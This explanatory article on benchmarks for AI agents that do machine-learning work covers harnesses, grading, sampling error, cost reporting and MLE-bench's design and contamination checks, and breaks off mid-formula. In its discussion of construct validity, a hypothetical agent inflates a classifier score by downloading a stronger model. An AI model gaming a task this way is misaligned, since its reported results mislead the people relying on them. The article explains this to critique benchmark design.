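# Benchmarks for AI agents that do machine learning: what they measure and what they can forecast

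## How agent benchmarks are built, and what the surveys of them cover

A machine learning benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed rule for scoring attempts at them, which lets researchers compare different systems. For decades these systems were trained models. An image classifier, for example, labeled a set of photographs, and its score was the share it labeled correctly. Since about 2023, researchers have also built benchmarks in which the system does the work of a machine learning engineer. The system gets a computer and either a dataset or a published paper, and it has to write the code, run the experiments and submit a result.

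People well outside the field follow these scores because many forecasts of explosive AI progress assume that AI systems will soon do AI research themselves, as Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) note in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* Whether a rising score supports such a forecast depends heavily on what the benchmark measures and how.

### Agents, harnesses and older automation

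A large language model (LLM) takes in text and produces more text, but it can't open a file or start a training run by itself. An LLM agent is an LLM that works over many steps with tools, using software called a harness, which many papers call a scaffold. The harness gives the model its instructions, runs any command in the model's output on a computer, and adds the result to the text the model reads next. Yehudai, Eden and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Evaluation of LLM-based Agents*, treat an agent as a backbone model plus a harness. Mohammadi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents*, compare testing an LLM alone to examining an engine, and testing an agent to assessing the whole car under various driving conditions.

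*Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) models the agent's loop as a random process. At step i the agent draws an action Aᵢ from a probability distribution that depends on the model, its tools, the previous state of the environment (Eᵢ₋₁) and the agent's last observation (Oᵢ₋₁). A fixed rule then updates the state, Eᵢ = h(Eᵢ₋₁, Oᵢ₋₁, Aᵢ), and the environment returns a new observation Oᵢ. The state includes the log of everything that has happened, which the agent can read, and the condition of the underlying system, which it can inspect only through its tools.

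Because each action is a random draw, the same agent can succeed at a task on one run and fail on the next. Mohammadi and colleagues describe two ways to report this. Pass@k is the probability of at least one success in k attempts, and pass^k is the probability that all k attempts succeed. An agent that succeeds half the time, independently on each run, has a pass@4 of about 94% and a pass^4 of about 6%.

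Software that improves machine-learning models is older than language models. In earlier automated machine learning, a person defines a search space, such as learning rates from 0.0001 to 0.1, networks of 10 to 50 layers, and a choice of three training algorithms. A program picks a combination, trains a model with it, scores the model on validation data, and uses the score to pick the next combination. More ambitious versions also search over the network's architecture. The program can't try anything outside the search space. If a tenth of the training photographs are mislabelled and nobody made relabelling an option, the program will keep tuning a model on bad data. An agent that writes code could open the files, notice the bad labels, and write a script to fix them, though its script could also make the labels worse.

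Some systems combine the two approaches. AlphaEvolve (2025), which Kirgis and colleagues include in their catalogue of experiments, uses a language model to propose changes to a program and an evolutionary search to test the candidates automatically. The language model replaces the hand-written search space, but a fixed score still guides the search.

### The parts of a benchmark, in one invented task

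Take an invented task: improve an image classifier in 12 hours on one GPU, the type of processor on which most models train.

The instruction states the goal, the location of the files and the format of the submission. It should also specify what the agent may use, such as whether it can download a pretrained classifier. Otherwise, two agents given the same task may end up solving quite different problems.

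The environment is the computer the agent works on. Designers usually supply a container, an isolated software installation that they can reset to the same state before every run. In this case, the container holds 50,000 labelled photographs, a terminal, and a training script that produces a classifier with 71% accuracy.

The agent also has a budget of 12 hours and one GPU, and often a cap on what the model itself may cost to run. Besides limiting spending, the budget affects which skill the task tests. If one training run takes two hours, the agent has time for about six and has to choose them carefully. If a run takes ten minutes, it has time for about seventy and might do well by trying things more or less at random, even though the wording of the task would be nearly the same.

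The benchmark includes another 10,000 photographs as hidden test data. A classifier can memorise the photographs it trains on, so its accuracy on those is a poor measure of how well it classifies new ones. The agent must not see the test labels, since it could tune the classifier to them or copy them into its answer. To check its progress, the agent has to set aside part of the training data.

When time runs out, a grader turns the submission into a score. For this task, the grader can be a short script that runs the classifier on the hidden photographs, compares its labels with the correct ones and computes the accuracy. Suppose the accuracy is 79%.

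Whether 79% is a good result depends on the human baseline. Suppose five experienced engineers had the same machine for the same 12 hours and reached 84% on average. Benchmarks often put different tasks on one scale by setting the starting solution at 0 and the human result at 1. The agent's normalised score is then (79 − 71) / (84 − 71), or about 0.62. If the designers had recruited stronger engineers who reached 91%, the same classifier would score 0.40.

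Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary Perspectives on the Evaluation of LLM-Based AI Agents*, describe the process more generally. An environment supplies a task, an agent responds, an evaluator judges the response, and the evaluation produces metrics. This outline is useful, but it doesn't separately include the budget or the human baseline, which can affect results in machine-learning work as much as the agent does.

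### Verifiable tasks, open-ended research and validity

The classifier task is verifiable, meaning that a program can check success against a metric the designers fixed in advance. In open-ended research, the researcher must also choose the hypotheses, decide what evidence would settle them and judge when the question has been answered. One question Kirgis and colleagues gave agents was about how the personas that language models take on are structured and how they can be controlled. Nobody could write a script in advance to score the answers, because part of the work is deciding what an answer would look like. They write that agents "can't hill-climb their way into choosing a set of candidate hypotheses", where hill-climbing means making small changes and keeping those that raise the score.

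Real projects mix open-ended and verifiable work. A researcher with an open question about personas will still spend days making a training script run faster, and that improvement is very easy to verify. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much of the progress at the leading AI companies comes from open-ended research and how much from hill-climbing on well-specified objectives. This matters for any forecast, because if hill-climbing accounts for most of the progress, verifiable benchmarks cover more of the work behind that progress than their critics think.

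Construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects the ability it is meant to measure. Suppose the classifier task is meant to test skill at devising better training methods, and an agent scores 90% by downloading a much stronger classifier it found online. The accuracy is real, but the score reflects the agent's ability to find an existing classifier, so it has poor construct validity as a measure of devising training methods.

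Predictive validity is how well a score predicts performance on other, untested work. To check it, one could rank twenty agents on the classifier task, give each a week to build a speech recogniser, and see whether the ranking holds. The result applies only to the work checked, so a score that predicts success with speech recognisers may not predict success in research on personas. One kind of validity also does not guarantee the other, since the downloading agent may do very well on the speech task too by downloading a speech recogniser.

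### Where the surveys place machine-learning work

By 2026 there were enough agent benchmarks that researchers had published surveys of them. Yehudai and colleagues, in the Findings of the ACL, a computational linguistics conference, look at the field from five perspectives: the core abilities of agents (planning, tool use, self-reflection and memory), benchmarks for particular applications, benchmarks for generalist agents, the dimensions along which benchmarks differ, and the software that developers use to evaluate their own agents. They cover machine-learning work mainly under applications, which they divide into web, software-engineering, scientific and conversational agents. Machine learning falls under scientific agents, where they group benchmarks by stage of research, from generating ideas through designing experiments and writing code to peer review. They put CORE-Bench and PaperBench,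 which test whether agents can reproduce published papers, under writing code.

The survey is only loosely related to benchmarks for agents that do machine learning. Its overview charts include neither MLE-bench, which draws its tasks from Kaggle data-science competitions, nor RE-Bench, a set of seven research-engineering problems with human experts for comparison. The authors' search terms may partly explain this. The examples they give include "tool use evaluation" and "web agent benchmark", and none concerns machine learning.

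Zhu and colleagues sort benchmarks by the environment in which the agent acts (coding, web, operating system, mobile, scientific or game) and, separately, by the ability they test. They list MLE-bench, MLAgentBench and MLGym under scientific environments. According to the survey, these benchmarks share a workspace that combines a file system, a code interpreter and a shell, where the agent edits files and runs scripts. But software-engineering agents also get a shell and a file system, and the survey lists ML-Bench under both coding and science.

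Mohammadi and colleagues, who work at the software company SAP, classify evaluations by what they examine and how they examine it. The first part covers an agent's outward behaviour, capabilities, reliability and safety. The second covers interaction modes, data, graders, tools and test environments. They cite CORE-Bench and PaperBench only as examples of measuring task completion, because they mostly have business software in mind. None of these three surveys has a separate category for machine-learning work.

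The five dimensions in Yehudai and colleagues show what this costs. They compare eight benchmarks by:

- data curation, meaning whether people wrote the tasks, software generated them, or both
- environment, which is dynamic if the agent's actions change what it sees next and static if they don't
- interface, such as code, predefined tools or a graphical screen
- metric
- whether the benchmark explicitly includes safety constraints

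PaperBench is the only research benchmark of the eight. Its entries are hybrid data, a dynamic environment, a code interface, an end-to-end metric and no safety constraints. SWE-Lancer, a collection of freelance programming jobs, has the same five entries, so the table does not distinguish replicating a research paper from fixing a bug for pay. The scheme does separate machine-learning work from other tasks such as web browsing. It has no entry for the compute budget, the human baseline or the agent's access to test data, which are likely to differ between machine-learning benchmarks.

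### Gaps that the surveys agree on

The most common complaint about agent benchmarks is that they record little beyond how a run ended. Oh and colleagues collected 44 agent benchmarks from February 2023 to February 2026 and sorted them by how finely each one grades a run. Only 4 grade every turn. Another 10, including PaperBench, award credit at milestones, and about 30, including MLAgentBench and CORE-Bench, give a single verdict at the end. Oh and colleagues say their collection is not exhaustive, so the proportions describe the field only roughly, but such a small share suggests that grading every turn is rare.

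In the invented classifier task, suppose one agent misreads the data format in the first hour and spends the next eleven training on garbled data, while another builds an excellent classifier but saves it under the wrong file name. Both score zero, and nobody could tell from the scores alone that the second needs only a trivial fix. Finer grading takes a lot of time and money, though. Oh and colleagues point out that a run can exceed a hundred steps, that a person may need a couple of hours just to understand how a task works, and that using leading models as annotators over such long runs costs more than many researchers can afford.

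Yehudai and colleagues add that most benchmarks do not separate the quality of the model from the quality of the harness. If one company's agent scores 0.62 on the classifier task and another's scores 0.70, the higher score may come from a better model or from a harness that handles long training runs better. They recommend varying each component while holding the other fixed, and mention two frameworks, Harbor and Exgentic, that begin to make this practical. They also find that evaluations tend to neglect cost, which rewards agents that use a great deal of computation to get a slightly higher score. Of the eight benchmarks they compare, only τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, includes explicit safety constraints.

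Another gap concerns how answers are graded. Mohammadi and colleagues compare grading by code, by language models and by people. Code is consistent and reproducible, but too rigid for answers that require judgement. A language model given written criteria (an LLM judge) can assess such answers at scale. People are the most reliable graders of open-ended work, but also the slowest and most expensive. Code alone can grade the classifier task, but it could not score an explanation of why the agent's changes helped.

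Yehudai and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues both see LLM or agent judges as a way to avoid the cost of human grading. Zhu and colleagues also argue that as agents surpass people in some domains, human judgement may no longer fully capture what agents can achieve. Relying on these judges instead would require an independent way to check that they are right, and there is no obvious one for open-ended research.

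### What a survey can establish

A survey can show what kinds of benchmark exist, which designs are common and what nobody has built. The count of 44 is good evidence of how benchmarks grade, but not of whether any particular grade is correct. Yehudai and colleagues searched by keyword, followed citations forwards and backwards, used acceptance at a leading conference as the main sign of quality, and consulted experts, including the creators of leading benchmarks, but they do not describe rerunning any benchmarks.

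In the main text, they report that later work found over-optimistic results from WebVoyager, a popular test of web agents, and proposed a stricter alternative. In the appendix, they recommend WebVoyager for agents that rely on visual signals, with the newer tests as further options. The two passages don't quite contradict each other, because they selected benchmarks for community adoption, active maintenance and what leading developers report, and a popular, well-maintained benchmark can still overstate how well agents perform.

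Two scores are not necessarily comparable just because they appear in the same survey. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of difficult programming tasks, the main text says that model performance "remains below 25%", while the appendix puts the best result at around 46%. A reader who took the first number as the state of the art would be off by almost a factor of two. Newer models, different harnesses, or both could explain the gap, but the survey doesn't identify the cause.

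### Three ways to grade AI research

The general surveys sort benchmarks by environment or ability. Kirgis and colleagues sort evaluations of AI research by what the agent has to do and who decides whether it succeeded, which is more useful for judging whether agents can do research.

| Method | The agent's job | Grader | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiable task | Do well on a metric fixed in advance | Usually a program | MLE-bench, RE-Bench, CORE-Bench |
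| Blind peer review | Produce a complete research paper | Conference or workshop reviewers who don't know the author | AI Scientist-v2, Zochi |
| Grading by informed experts | Answer an open research question | People who know the question well, and know that an agent did the work | Shadow evaluations |

Sakana's AI Scientist-v2 and Intology's Zochi are agent systems that write whole papers. The authors propose shadow evaluations, in which an agent works on the central question of a paper that is not yet public, and the people who wrote that paper grade the result as if they were reviewing it for a conference.

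Verifiable tasks are objective, repeatable and easy to run in large numbers, but every task must reduce to metrics specified beforehand. Kirgis and colleagues also place MLR-Bench in this category, although it uses language models to grade complete manuscripts on 201 workshop topics against written rubrics. If a verifiable task is one that a program can check against a fixed metric, MLR-Bench doesn't qualify, and its scores are only as reliable as the language models' grading.

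Blind review can assess open-ended work, but it adds a lot of noise. In 2014 and 2021, the NeurIPS conference had two separate committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Selective reporting makes the results even less reliable, because generating a paper costs little and a developer can submit many, then announce the one that gets in without mentioning the rest.

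Grading by informed experts avoids some of these problems. The experts have spent months on the question, and their findings are not yet online, so the agent can't look them up or recall them from training. But the experts know that an agent wrote the paper, and they may prefer their own approach. Grading also takes days of an expert's time, so Kirgis and colleagues could cover only two papers, and the agents failed to answer either paper's question to a publishable standard. Two papers are too few for a trend line, whereas MLE-bench has 75 competitions that anyone with the budget can rerun on each new model. Forecasters can therefore find a trend to extend most easily among the verifiable tasks.

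## What makes two agent scores comparable

A trend line through verifiable benchmarks compares agents that different teams ran, often months apart and under different conditions. Some of those conditions can change a score substantially even when the model is the same.

### One model in two harnesses

In *MLExpert*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the same name to do machine-learning engineering. They tested it on MLE-bench Lite, a set of 22 past Kaggle competitions. An agent wins a medal in a competition if its score would have ranked high enough among the human entrants. They ran MLExpert and three other small models three times each in their own harness and three times each in Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding harness. The table gives the average medal rates, with the standard error across the three runs.

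| Model | MLExpert harness | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Nex-N2.5-mini | 47.0% ± 1.5 | 36.4% ± 6.9 |
| Ornith-1.5-35B-A3B | 39.4% ± 4.0 | 47.0% ± 3.0 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 37.9% ± 5.5 | 42.4% ± 4.0 |
| MLExpert | 72.7% ± 2.6 | 69.7% ± 1.5 |

Changing the harness added 4.5 points to the score of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which Du and colleagues trained further to make MLExpert. It lowered Nex-N2.5-mini's score by more than 10 points and moved that model from first to last among the three that Du and colleagues hadn't trained.

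ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, shows most clearly why the software around a model can matter this much. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how the official harness handled the company's model GPT-5.6 Sol. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, and once the conversation passed 175,000 characters it deleted the oldest messages. The model therefore had to work out each game afresh at every move, from a record of past moves and some brief notes. When OpenAI staff kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). ARC-AGI-3 isn't a machine-learning benchmark, but the same mechanism would apply to any long task.

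OpenAI benefits from a higher score, but ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, later measured an even bigger gap. In September 2026, its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the newer model scored 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% in one that used OpenAI's own features for retaining reasoning and summarising. In the second harness, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to "none". In the standard harness, the 62.7% was at the maximum setting, and Astra scored only 17.5% at "low".

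### Whether the harness matters more than the model

Researchers disagree about how typical such gaps are. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 54 benchmarks, running each model in both a shared harness and one from its own developer. After adjustment for benchmark difficulty, the range of the model effects was 5.2 times the range of the harness effects. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) also found mostly small harness effects when it ran three models in three harnesses on 642 programming tasks. The gap between the best and worst harness was less than two points for two of the models and 7.5 points for the third, Inkling.

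Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that the harness often matters more than the choice of model on long tasks, among leading models of similar strength. They cite SWE-bench Pro, where six leading models scored within 4.9 points of each other in the same harness. Claude Opus 4.5 gained 9.5 points, from 45.9% to 55.4%, when it moved from that harness to Claude Code. They took these numbers from Morph, a public leaderboard, and did not run the comparison themselves.

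Much of the disagreement comes from which models are compared. Shi and colleagues included both Claude Opus 4.6 and the tiny GPT-5-nano, so the model was likely to matter a lot. Their calculation also averages each harness's effect over all models and benchmarks, which hides cases where a harness helps one model and hurts another, as Claude Code did with Ornith and Nex. Swapping a weak model for a strong one probably matters more than swapping harnesses, but the harness can still change the order of closely matched models, which are the ones leaderboard readers mostly care about.

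A leaderboard can rank complete agents reliably but rank the models inside them poorly. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) estimated how well rankings on nine benchmarks would hold up under new conditions, on a scale from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (perfectly stable). For fixed pairs of model and harness, reliability on new tasks was between 0.935 and 0.994. For the models alone, whose ranking should also hold when the harness changes, it was between 0.148 and 0.841, depending on the benchmark.

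### Time, compute and tokens

Du and colleagues gave each agent up to 12 hours, 3,000 steps and one H200, a powerful data-centre GPU. If another team used the same harness and 12-hour limit with an older GPU, its agents would finish fewer training runs.

An agent's score also depends on how the benchmark grades unfinished work. Dan and colleagues allowed 50 minutes per task and graded whatever code the agent had written by then. Gemini 3.8 Flash ran out of time on 78 of the 642 tasks, but its unfinished work passed on 65 of those. Counting every timeout as a failure would have lowered its score from 94.9% to about 85%.

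Token use can differ a lot between harnesses even when accuracy barely changes. Dan and colleagues found that Kimi K3 solved 97.5% of the tasks in the mini-swe-agent harness, using 2.6 million tokens per solved task, and 96.0% in the Pi harness, using 1.3 million. A tight cap on tokens would probably have given Pi the higher score.

### One attempt or several

An agent's score also depends on how many attempts it gets. If each run succeeds independently with probability p, then pass@k, the chance of at least one success, is given by

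pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If an agent succeeds in 30% of single runs, the chance that four runs all fail is 0.7⁴, or about 24%, so it succeeds at least once in about 76% of sets of four. Both percentages correctly describe the same agent, and a chart that mixed the two measures would show a large improvement where there was none.

The calculation assumes that the agent has the same 30% chance on every task. Suppose instead that it always solves 30 tasks out of 100 and never solves the other 70. Its average on single runs is still 30%, but its pass@4 is also 30%, because extra attempts never help. So a published average isn't enough to work out pass@4, which requires repeated runs of each task.

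Several attempts are useful in practice only if the agent or a person can tell which one succeeded. In a Kaggle-style task, the agent can compare its attempts on data it has set aside, which works reasonably well. Open-ended research has no such check, so if an agent makes four attempts at a paper, a person has to read all four.

Scores also depend on whether a team reports its average run or its best. Du and colleagues report averages for the small models. For Qwen in their own harness, MLExpert, the mean and standard error fit only one set of three results: 10, 9 and 6 medals. The average medal rate is 38%, but the best run reached 45%. The same reasoning gives 11, 9 and 8 medals for the runs in Claude Code, an average of 42%. If one team reported its best run in MLExpert and another reported its average in Claude Code, MLExpert would appear better despite its lower average.

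### Sampling error on small task sets

Even with all of those choices fixed, 22 competitions are a small sample of the machine-learning tasks that an agent might face. If the tasks are a random sample and the agent attempts each one once, the standard error of its success rate p on n tasks is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

The standard error of a 38% medal rate on 22 tasks is √(0.38 × 0.62/22), or about 10 percentage points. For 65% on 75 tasks, the size of the full MLE-bench, it is about 5.5 points. A rough 95% range extends two standard errors each way, so the first result is compatible with a true rate from about 17% to 59%, and the second with about 54% to 76%. Qwen's 4.5-point gain from changing harness is one task out of 22.

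Du and colleagues give a standard error of only 5.5 points for Qwen's 37.9%. This is partly because they averaged three runs, but mostly because the figure measures only how much the result varied when the agent repeated the same 22 tasks. It doesn't account for how the result might differ on 22 other tasks.

The two kinds of error can be written separately. Let B be the variance between tasks in the agent's chance of success, and W the average variance between runs of the same task. With n tasks and r runs of each,

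(standard error)² = B/n + W/(nr).

Extra runs reduce only the second term, while reducing the first, B/n, requires more tasks. For a 38% success rate, B and W add up to 0.38 × 0.62, or 0.236. If they are equal, the standard error on 22 tasks is 10.3 percentage points with one run, 8.5 with three, and 7.3 with an unlimited number. If the agent always gets the same result on a given task, W is zero and extra runs do not reduce the standard error.

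Two agents' scores are easier to compare when both agents attempt the same tasks, because an unusually hard set lowers both scores. Dan and colleagues compared GLM-5.3 in two harnesses, Pi and mini-swe-agent, on the same 642 tasks. It solved 21 tasks only in Pi and 15 only in mini-swe-agent. Pi therefore scored 0.9 percentage points higher, but the 95% interval ran from 2.8 points ahead to 0.9 behind, so 642 tasks were too few to establish a one-point difference.

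Even large effects are hard to interpret when an experiment uses very few tasks. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) describes an experiment on 15 customer-service tasks from τ-bench in which changing only the harness moved GPT-4o's score by as much as 0.267, or four tasks. The noise from running the tasks only once was about 0.133, or two tasks.

More tasks don't fix everything either. Hardy and colleagues express the reliability of a model ranking as

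M / (M + T/n + H/h + E/(nh)),

where n is the number of tasks and h the number of harnesses. M is the variance from lasting differences between models, T comes from models that happen to suit particular tasks, H from models that happen to suit particular harnesses, and E is whatever remains. As n grows, T/n and E/(nh) disappear but H/h stays. On Online-Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark, they estimate that unlimited extra tasks would raise the reliability from 0.148 to just 0.153, and on none of the nine benchmarks would it rise by more than about 0.10.

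Spreading a fixed number of tasks over nine benchmarks, instead of using them all on one, raises the estimated reliability of a general ranking of agents from 0.44 to 0.75. This improvement applies to claims about agents in general. Someone who only wants to know which model is best at Kaggle competitions would gain little from adding airline-booking tasks.

### Cost beside accuracy

On a leaderboard that shows only accuracy, developers can rank higher by paying for extra attempts. In *AI Agents That Matter* (2024), Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues argued for reporting cost alongside accuracy.

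All five of those researchers then worked on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which does this for nine benchmarks. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) describes 21,730 runs with nine models, which cost about $40,000 in total. HAL's software runs the agents on hundreds of virtual machines at once and records every model call, with its tokens and price.

HAL plots agents' accuracy against their cost and draws a frontier through those with the best accuracy for the money. The frontier also allows for mixtures of agents. Suppose one agent solves 50% of tasks at $1 per task and another solves 70% at $3. A user who chooses between them by coin toss for each task would solve 60% at an average of $2. A third agent that solves 58% at $2 therefore falls below the frontier, even though neither of the other two is both cheaper and more accurate.

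The differences in cost were often far larger than the differences in accuracy. On Online-Mind2Web, GPT-5 in one harness cost $171 and Claude Sonnet 4 in another cost $1,577, with accuracies two percentage points apart. The most expensive run was on the cost-accuracy frontier in only one of the nine benchmarks. In 21 of 36 comparisons, a higher reasoning effort setting gave the same or lower accuracy. These were 2025 models, and the result may not hold for newer ones. Astra's score in the standard ARC-AGI-3 harness, for instance, rose with each increase in effort from "low" to "max".

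Dollar costs also go out of date. Kapoor and colleagues note that the price of OpenAI's o3 model had fallen by 80% since its release, which would move o3 on the chart without any change to the model. They also report token counts, which don't depend on prices. But token counts alone don't show which model is cheaper to run. Shi and colleagues found that three leading models used fewer tokens than five cheaper ones at every level of task difficulty, yet the cheaper models still cost only a third to half as much per attempt.

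### Shared harnesses

Before HAL, comparable results were hard to find. Kapoor and colleagues found that only two of their nine benchmarks already had results for four or more of their models in the same harness. HAL provides common software for running the benchmarks, but most of its agents were built for a single benchmark. The team also wrote a generalist harness and ran it on three of the nine. It usually cost less, but on CORE-Bench Hard the specialised harness scored higher in 9 of 12 comparisons.

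Yehudai and colleagues say that HAL does not let one harness run on every benchmark, and that Harbor and Exgentic are meant to solve this with a common protocol between agents and benchmarks. In Harbor, which Shi and colleagues extended, every task is described by its instruction, environment, tests and reference solution. Each benchmark needs one adapter to fit that format and each agent needs one connection to Harbor, so 80 benchmarks and 22 agents need 102 integrations, compared with up to 1,760 without a common format.

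An adapter can introduce errors, so Shi and colleagues ran the same agents and models on the original and adapted versions of the benchmarks and compared the scores. These checks missed some errors. Reviewers later examined four tasks from GAIA2, a test of general assistants, and found that the adapter never triggered the events the grader required, so no agent could have passed them.

### Identical harness or best effort

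Researchers can reasonably compare models in two ways. They can run every model in the same harness to find out which does best under equal conditions, or give each model the harness that suits it best to find out how much it can do with good tools. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score, clearly labelled.

Using the same harness for both models is better for telling whether a gain came from the model. MLExpert beat the Qwen model it was built from by about 35 points in the harness that Du and colleagues designed, and by about 27 points in Claude Code. Du and colleagues trained MLExpert in their own harness, so some of the 35-point gain may come from familiarity with its tools. The 27-point gain in Claude Code is much better evidence that the training improved the model more generally.

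Testing every model in the same harness can still favour some models over others. Kapoor and colleagues found that, on Online-Mind2Web, Claude models did better with the BrowserUse harness and OpenAI's models did better with SeeAct. A leaderboard that used only one of these harnesses would favour one company's models.

Best-effort scores are closer to what a buyer gets and to what a forecaster needs to know about present abilities. OpenAI argues for best-effort testing on the grounds that evaluations should use the settings its models run with in its products. But effort is hard to equalise, because a company will tune a harness for its own model much more carefully than an outside evaluator will tune one for a rival's model. Rising best-effort scores may also partly reflect better harnesses.

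The worst option is to compare a score from the standard harness with one from a different harness. When Astra came out, many reports compared its 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the standard harness. TNW, the technology news site that published the article, acknowledges in it that it had made the same mistake. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement. The 38.3% that OpenAI got for Sol with its own settings isn't comparable with Astra's 99.9% either, because it comes from the public games and Astra's comes from a set that ARC Prize doesn't publish in full.

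Zhang and colleagues consider it valid to test every model in the same harness. As an alternative, they propose testing every model in every harness and reporting how much of the variation in scores comes from the model, the harness, and particular combinations of the two. This would answer both questions, but it is expensive. Shi and colleagues used only two harnesses per model, and running their 54 benchmarks still cost more than $300,000 in computing.

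## Benchmarks built from Kaggle competitions

Kaggle is a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. A company or research group posts a dataset and a metric, teams train models and upload predictions for test items whose labels they can't see, and the site ranks the teams by score. The rankings stay online afterwards, so an old competition comes with a problem, a grading rule and a human baseline. Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI turned 75 of these competitions into a benchmark called *MLE-bench*, partly to find out how close agents were to speeding up AI research.

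### From an old competition to a medal

MLE-bench contains 75 Kaggle competitions, chosen from 5,673 finished ones. Excluding community-run competitions, which Kaggle vets less carefully, left 586. Engineers reviewed these by hand and kept a competition only if it called for skills that machine-learning engineers still use, its description was clear enough to work from, and they could compute its metric themselves. They also avoided datasets widely used outside Kaggle. At least two engineers from leading AI companies screened each of the final 75.

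They also estimated how long an experienced engineer would need today to write a sensible solution, excluding model training time. The estimate was under two hours for 22 competitions, two to ten hours for 38, and more than ten hours for 15. The 22 competitions in the shortest group make up MLE-bench Lite, which the MLExpert team used.

Kaggle often keeps test labels secret even after a competition ends. In those cases, Chan and colleagues made a new test set from part of the public training data, usually a tenth. They checked that Kaggle's sample submission scored about the same on the old and new sets. Still, an agent's score and the human scores it is compared with usually come from different test data. The effect probably averages out over 75 competitions but could matter a lot in a single one. A competition on kidney images had only eight training images, so Chan and colleagues used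 three as the test set and left the agent five.

The agent gets the competition's description, the data and a page of instructions. In the standard set-up, it has 24 hours on a machine with 36 virtual processor cores and one A10 GPU with 24 GB of memory. It must train a model and save the model's predictions in a plain table. The rules forbid filling in the table from the language model's own knowledge or looking at other people's solutions. The agent can use a small server to check whether its file has the right format, but not to get a score. Human entrants could often make up to five scored submissions a day, so the agent's task is harder in this respect.

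The grader then finds where the agent's score would have ranked on the competition's final leaderboard and applies Kaggle's medal rules. In competitions with 1,000 teams or more, bronze goes to the top 10%, silver to the top 5%, and gold to the top ten plus one extra place for every 500 teams. With 1,500 teams, for example, the first 13 places earn gold, places 14 to 75 silver, and places 76 to 150 bronze. An agent that would have placed 151st gets no medal, although it scored better than about 90% of the teams.

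The headline score is the share of attempts that earn a medal of any colour, so an attempt that just misses bronze counts the same as one that crashes. Small competitions give medals to a larger share of teams. With 150 teams, the top 40% earn at least bronze, so 60th place gets a medal.

### The first results, in 2024

The best agent that Chan and colleagues tested was o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, in AIDE, a harness built for Kaggle competitions. It won a medal in 16.9% of attempts and failed to produce a valid submission in about 17%. GPT-4o, an older model, won a medal in 8.7% of attempts with AIDE, but in only 4.4% and 0.8% with two general-purpose harnesses. In the general-purpose harnesses, GPT-4o tended to end its runs early, sometimes within minutes, while AIDE kept prompting it to improve its score until time ran out.

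Allowing more attempts raised scores a lot. With eight attempts per competition, o1-preview won a medal in 34.1% of competitions. GPT-4o needed six attempts per competition to match o1-preview's score with one.

Extra time helped less. Giving GPT-4o 100 hours instead of 24 raised its medal rate from 8.7% to 11.8%. The number of medals sometimes fell during a run because AIDE replaced a better solution with a worse one that it had wrongly ranked as its best.

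GPT-4o won medals in 9.1% of attempts without a GPU, 8.7% with one and 10.2% with two, differences that are within the noise. Chan and colleagues read several logs from the two-GPU runs and found no attempt to use the second GPU. An agent that plans its training runs better could benefit much more from extra hardware, so this result may not hold for newer models.

### Tests for copying and memory

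Good solutions to many Kaggle competitions are public, so a language model may have been trained on them. Chan and colleagues looked for signs of this in several ways.

To catch copied code, MLE-bench compared every medal-winning submission with the top 50 public notebooks for its competition, using software that ignores variable names and looks for shared sequences of code. No submission exceeded the threshold of 60% similarity. A language model also checked the logs for broken rules. It flagged 14.1% of o1-preview's medal-winning submissions as handwritten, but human reviewers found that these were all false alarms.

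Copied ideas are harder to detect than copied code, so MLE-bench measured how familiar GPT-4o's base model was with each competition. The measure was the average probability the model gave to each token of the competition's main page and its five most popular discussion posts, since a model usually gives higher probabilities to text it has seen in training. Familiarity did not correlate with performance. Rewriting all 75 descriptions to remove the competition's name and any mention of Kaggle also barely changed GPT-4o's medal rate, which went from 8.5% to 8.4%.

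This is decent evidence that GPT-4o wasn't simply reciting solutions, but weaker evidence against subtler help from memory. The standard errors on those two medal rates were 0.6 and 1.0 percentage points, so the experiment could easily have missed a drop of two points, nearly a quarter of the score. GPT-4o could also have recognized a competition from its dataset even after the rewriting. The tests covered only GPT-4o, and Chan and colleagues don't guarantee the same result for later models. They also mention that GPT-4's base model could recite several rows of data from Kaggle's Titanic competition.

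### How the search harnesses work

Most of the high scores since then come from harnesses that search through programs. Each candidate is a complete script that loads the data, trains a model and writes the predictions. The harness prompts the language model for a first script, runs it, and records its score on data held out from the training set. It then prompts the model to fix a crash, improve a working script or start again with a different idea. The scripts form a tree, with each revision branching off the script it modified.

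AIDE mostly builds on the best script so far, so it can get stuck on one approach. If an early script that uses decision trees scores well, AIDE may spend the whole day adjusting that script and never try the neural network that would have won.

Du, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *MLEvolve*, describe a harness that tries to avoid this trap. A script earns a reward of −1 if it fails, 1 if it runs without beating the best score in its branch, and 2 if it beats it. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the harness then picks the branch i with the highest value of

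Qᵢ + c√(ln(N + 1)/Nᵢ),

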